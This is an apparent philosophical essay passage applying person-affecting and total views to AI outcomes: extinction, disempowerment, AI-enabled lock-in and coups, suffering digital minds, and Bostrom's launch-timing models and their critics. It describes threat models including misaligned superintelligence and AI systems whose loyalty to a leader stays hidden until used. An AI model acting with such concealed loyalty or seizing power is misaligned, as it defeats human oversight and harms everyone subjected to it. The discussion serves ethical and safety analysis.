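A third reply is that if lost value is what makes a future bad, too many futures count as bad. The EA Forum entry on dystopias notes that classical utilitarianism might count a world as a dystopia even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because the permanent loss could be enormous if far better lives were possible. In our example, if people could have been at 10,000, a permanent future at 80 would lose 99.2% of the available value. It seems strange to put this future in the same category as a world in chains. A defender of the narrow view can explain the difference by pointing out that the people living at 80 have nothing to complain about.

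That is a good reason to distinguish lost value from wrongs done to people, but it doesn't show that lost value is irrelevant when we choose. If existing people gain nothing from the policy and nobody would suffer in either future, a narrow view permits us to toss a coin to decide whether all later generations are at 80 or at 5. It is very hard to believe that so little is at stake. Someone who gives up the narrow view for this reason can still accept what it implies about hopeless states, because people at −5 can complain about their misery whether or not we were permitted to create people at 5.

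## What the views say about lasting outcomes of advanced AI

Many of the permanent states that people now worry about involve advanced AI. Writers on the subject usually have in mind artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do almost any intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence, which could do it far better than any of us. They discuss at least five outcomes that matter here:

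1. Extinction: a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours kills everyone.
2. Comfortable disempowerment: people live well, but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take back control.
3. Lasting oppression: a small group uses AI to rule everyone else and never loses power.
4. Mass suffering of artificial minds: somebody creates an enormous number of digital beings whose lives are miserable.
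5. Delay: AI that could cure diseases and reverse ageing arrives late or never, and people die who could have lived much longer.

People could become disempowered even if AI never rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI can replace both, institutions may stop serving people even though nobody planned it. People's lives could then be comfortable or terrible, depending on what the institutions do instead.

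### How AI could make values or power permanent

Until now, every tyranny has depended on people. Dictators die, their successors have other ideas, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these obstacles to permanence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An institution could store a detailed record of its values, or even digital minds that hold them, and error correction could keep the copies intact almost indefinitely.
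2. AGI systems could do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers. The institution could check them against the stored originals and correct any drift.
3. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, it could suppress its rivals and survive most natural disasters.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that it would be technically possible, though not necessarily likely, for an institution using advanced AI to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. This would require a reliable way to make AI systems pursue chosen values, and one institution or alliance would have to become dominant. The preserved values could be good, or could include a procedure for revising them.

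In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss how a small group might get such power. Seizing a country usually requires many people to help, or at least not to resist. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people, and the loyalty might be hidden until the leader used it. If the leader also programmed the systems to ignore any later change of mind, the regime would be permanent even in the strict sense.

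### Risks of astronomical suffering

Some writers worry more about creating a horrific future than about losing a wonderful one. They use "s-risks" to mean risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, distinguishes several causes in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*. Suffering could be a by-product of something people want, as it is in factory farming. Somebody could inflict it deliberately, out of sadism or to carry out a threat. It could also occur in nature, if people spread wild animals to other planets.

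The main argument is that new technology could greatly increase the scale of suffering, because it lets people do more of whatever they are already doing. A civilisation that spreads through space could contain far more beings than exist today. Most people who buy factory-farmed meat don't want animals to suffer, but the industry has grown anyway. Digital minds might be cheaper to copy than animals are to breed, and they might look so unlike us that few people would care about them. So even a small probability of such a future could mean an enormous amount of expected suffering.

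The comparison with farming shows that terrible suffering doesn't require malice. It is much weaker evidence of how likely such suffering is, because we don't know whether artificial minds could suffer or whether useful ones would have to. Superintelligence might also help prevent such suffering, as Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor pointed out in 2017.

On any of the views we have discussed, artificial minds count only if they have welfare. A program that prints cries of pain but feels nothing, and for which nothing can go well or badly, has no welfare level and no complaint. An artificial mind whose life is below the neutral level has as serious a complaint as a human being at the same level. When we aren't sure whether a mind has welfare, we can weight its complaint by the probability that it does. At a probability of 10%, a million such minds would count, in expectation, as much as 100,000 beings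 who certainly have welfare.

### Five outcomes compared

The table applies the earlier verdicts to the five outcomes. Asymmetric views, which count the misery of new people but not their happiness, can also be narrow or wide. The narrow and wide columns compare the first four outcomes with a future in which different people have excellent lives, while the asymmetric column compares them with a future that has no later people or minds.

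| Outcome | Presentism | Narrow views | Wide views | Asymmetric views | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bad for the people it kills | The same | The same | The same, but it also prevents any later misery | Also loses the welfare of everyone who would have lived later |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Bad only if people alive now lose by it | Gives later people with good lives no complaint | Worse if other people could have had better lives | Later good lives don't make it better | Better than extinction, but perhaps far worse than the best futures |
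| Lasting oppression | Bad for people alive now | Also bad for later people if they are miserable | Also counts poor lives above the neutral level | Can be worse than extinction | Worse than extinction if total welfare is negative |
| Suffering artificial minds | Doesn't count minds that don't exist yet | Counts their misery | Counts their misery | Can be worse than extinction | Bad, though enough happiness could outweigh it |
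| Delay | Bad for people who die waiting, unless waiting makes them safer | Better lives for different people give no reason to wait | Better lives for different people can justify waiting | Preventing later misery can justify waiting | A lower risk of losing the future can justify a long wait |

Presentism differs most from the other views about artificial minds, while narrow and wide views differ most about comfortable disempowerment.

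### Bostrom's argument for launching soon

Delay matters most to people who are already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if we consider only their interests. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, but in our terms it is presentism. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status.

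Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people sometimes use. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases remaining life expectancy when

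(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would leave people with about as many expected years of life as never launching. This break-even risk is so high because people could expect to live very long after a successful launch. If they could expect only 60 years, compared with 40 without a launch, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

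### What the fuller models add

We could also launch later, after more work on safety. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly mortality rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p₀ now and declines continuously at rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if we wait

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

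years, or launch immediately if this is negative. Here are the results of the formula when the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. In the second row, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 774, but the launch still has almost a one in three chance of killing everyone.

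Bostrom then allows for the possibilities that people care less about years in the distant future, that life after a launch is better, and that an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The next table uses his formulas and middle values to show how these assumptions affect the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
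|---|---|
| 40 years against 1,400 | 97% |
| Future years also count for 3% less each year | 44% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% |

The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on counting a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as a year of life now. Even with discounting, the tolerable risk is far higher than most people would expect.

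Another of Bostrom's models divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between its arrival and its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can first study the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. If so, it is in many cases best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years before fully releasing it.

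He also considers changes in mortality before the launch. If we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to about as many deaths among existing people as waiting less than ten years does now. If AGI made the world more dangerous before its full release, shorter pauses would be better.

Another model includes safety tests. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another 20%. For example, if its risk is then 30%, it has a 30% chance of failing the test. The best policy in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

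The best launch date for advanced AI differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 and ill has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have fewer years left.

### Outcomes worse than death

None of these models includes an outcome worse than death. A failed launch kills people but doesn't reduce the welfare they had before it, and every year of life has positive value. Bostrom does discuss oppression, but as a danger of pausing AI development. He suggests that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that leads towards totalitarianism, or that moving AI work into the military could increase the risk of a coup. Similar regimes could also follow a launch, but the calculations don't include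 them.

He also notes that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't have the goals its makers intended, might not kill everyone. The tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher than that of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. This holds if the survivors have good lives, but if they are miserable, it would have been better for them to die.

To illustrate how much this matters, we can add a fate worse than death to the simplest model. This isn't part of Bostrom's paper, and the probability is invented. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that are as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good. The probability of success is then 0.8 − x, so launching is better than never launching when

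1,400 × (0.8 − x) − 1,400 × 0.2 > 40,

which means that

x < 0.6 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.571.

The tolerable risk of death falls from about 97% to about 57%. Each percentage point of probability that we move from success to the terrible outcome lowers the tolerable risk of death by two points, because people both lose the good years and suffer the bad ones. If the bad years were four times as bad as the good years were good, launching would be worse than never launching, even with no risk of death.

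Few of the victims would endure 1,400 such years unless they were unable or unwilling to die. Permanence matters to existing people in that case. The medicine that makes a long life possible could also be used to keep people alive in terrible conditions against their will.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström expresses dismay at the paper, partly because Bostrom's earlier writing had done so much to make people take the distant future seriously. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, promoting the bold claim that we should hurry towards superintelligence but retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that this follows if only existing people matter.

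Readers raised the same concern on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper. He replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting perspective correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers normally work out what a single moral perspective implies. The paper also explicitly denies that its analysis supports any particular policy by itself. This is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, which the paper recommends as the appropriate one without restricting it to people who share the perspective.

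Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. Existing people care about what happens after they die, and he doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a thousand years of life. Bostrom discusses caring about others but concludes that the effects roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. This leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom accepted on the forum that people also have such preferences, and said that they belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

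A person-affecting view can count existing people's preference for human survival, and even a modest preference would change the results. One reader recalculated the timing model on the assumption that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In our example with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, this preference would justify waiting about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be about 16% instead of 32%.

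Consent is another problem, because nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that we can analyse the risks to inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is right, but it means even a launch that would raise everyone's life expectancy could wrong people who had refused to take the risk.

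Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the second option leads to very unequal results. These replies have some force, but developers who launch a system they expect to kill everyone are doing more than letting technology progress.

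In the models, the risk falls while people wait, so after one year the recommended wait is one year shorter. A commenter was therefore mistaken to worry that the models would postpone the launch for ever because people who always have 40 years left would always get the same advice to wait. Bostrom describes a more realistic way that delay could become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades.

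Several readers pointed out that lives could get longer without superintelligence, and that AI might leave people in inescapable servitude. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer. The models could account for that progress by changing their mortality rates. Servitude is a more basic problem because the models don't include it, and including it would require negative values for some years of life.

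An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), showed that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the moral perspective chosen. It found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Any individual is far more likely to die next year than humanity is to go extinct, so individuals lose more by waiting. Binder drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

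### Torres on extinction by superintelligence

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. The answer depends on the distinction between going extinct, a process that happens to people, and being extinct, the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Torres groups views by what they add to this shared view.

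| Type of view | Extinction by violence | Extinction because people freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Bad only because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss views | Also bad because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist views | Usually bad as a process, but followed by a better state | Good |

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the result by imagining a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong. Nobody is coerced, and the last people die about 120 years later. Someone with an equivalence view has no objection if the persuasion was honest, but people with further-loss views may mourn the missing happy lives, the end of art and science, or the disappearance of the only beings who can act morally. Some of them estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people.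 If so, the missing lives would matter far more to them than eight billion deaths.

Narveson's theory is one of Torres's examples of an equivalence view, but a person-affecting view that includes the Asymmetry needn't be one. Under the Asymmetry, being extinct matters if the alternative is a hopeless state, because being extinct prevents miserable lives in the future.

Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone. But Torres thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe if it is possible, since it would kill more people than any other. It might also be worse for its victims than an ordinary disaster, because they couldn't offer each other the usual comfort that it isn't the end of the world. Knowing that nobody would survive to continue anything they valued could cause a special kind of despair.

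The paper also shows that people who agree about preventing human extinction may mean different things by "human". Torres quotes an earlier definition from Bostrom that equates humanity with Earth-originating intelligent life. Under that definition, a superintelligence that killed and replaced us could count as humanity's continuation. If it had a wonderful life, the total view might favour the replacement. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of our replacements is no reason to bring them into existence, so it can't make up for killing us.

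### Whether long-term AI risk becomes unimportant

A person-affecting view gives reason to set aside some long-term AI risks, but not all of them. On such a view, the main reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill people alive today. On a narrow person-affecting view, comfortable disempowerment also matters only for its effects on people alive today, as long as later people have good lives.

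The long term can matter even to presentists, because existing people will live to see it if superintelligence works as Bostrom hopes. At a mortality rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, about half of them would still be alive after a thousand years. They would have an interest in whether a dictator had locked in power, and whether anyone could correct mistakes made at the launch. Presentists who argue for an early launch because it would let people live longer must also count what could go wrong during those longer lives.

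For views that count the misery of new people, long-term risk can matter more than anything that happens to existing people. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a launch has no risk of killing anyone and a 99% chance of giving each existing person 1,400 good years. In the remaining 1% of cases, existing people get 1,400 equally bad years, and the launch also creates 100 artificial minds for each of them, which suffer just as badly for just as long. For each existing person, the expected benefit is

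(0.99 × 1,400) − (0.01 × 1,400) = 1,372 years,

but the expected suffering of the artificial minds is

0.01 × 100 × 1,400 = 1,400 years.

A view that adds up complaints would therefore forbid the launch if the alternative were never to launch, even though everyone alive would stand to gain enormously from it. If the minds had only a 10% chance of having welfare, their expected suffering would fall to 140 years and the launch would be permissible. It would also be permissible in the original case if the chance of the terrible outcome were reduced from 1% to 0.5%. Someone with this view could have strong reasons to find out whether artificial minds can suffer and to prevent oppressive lock-in, without believing that anyone should create more happy people.
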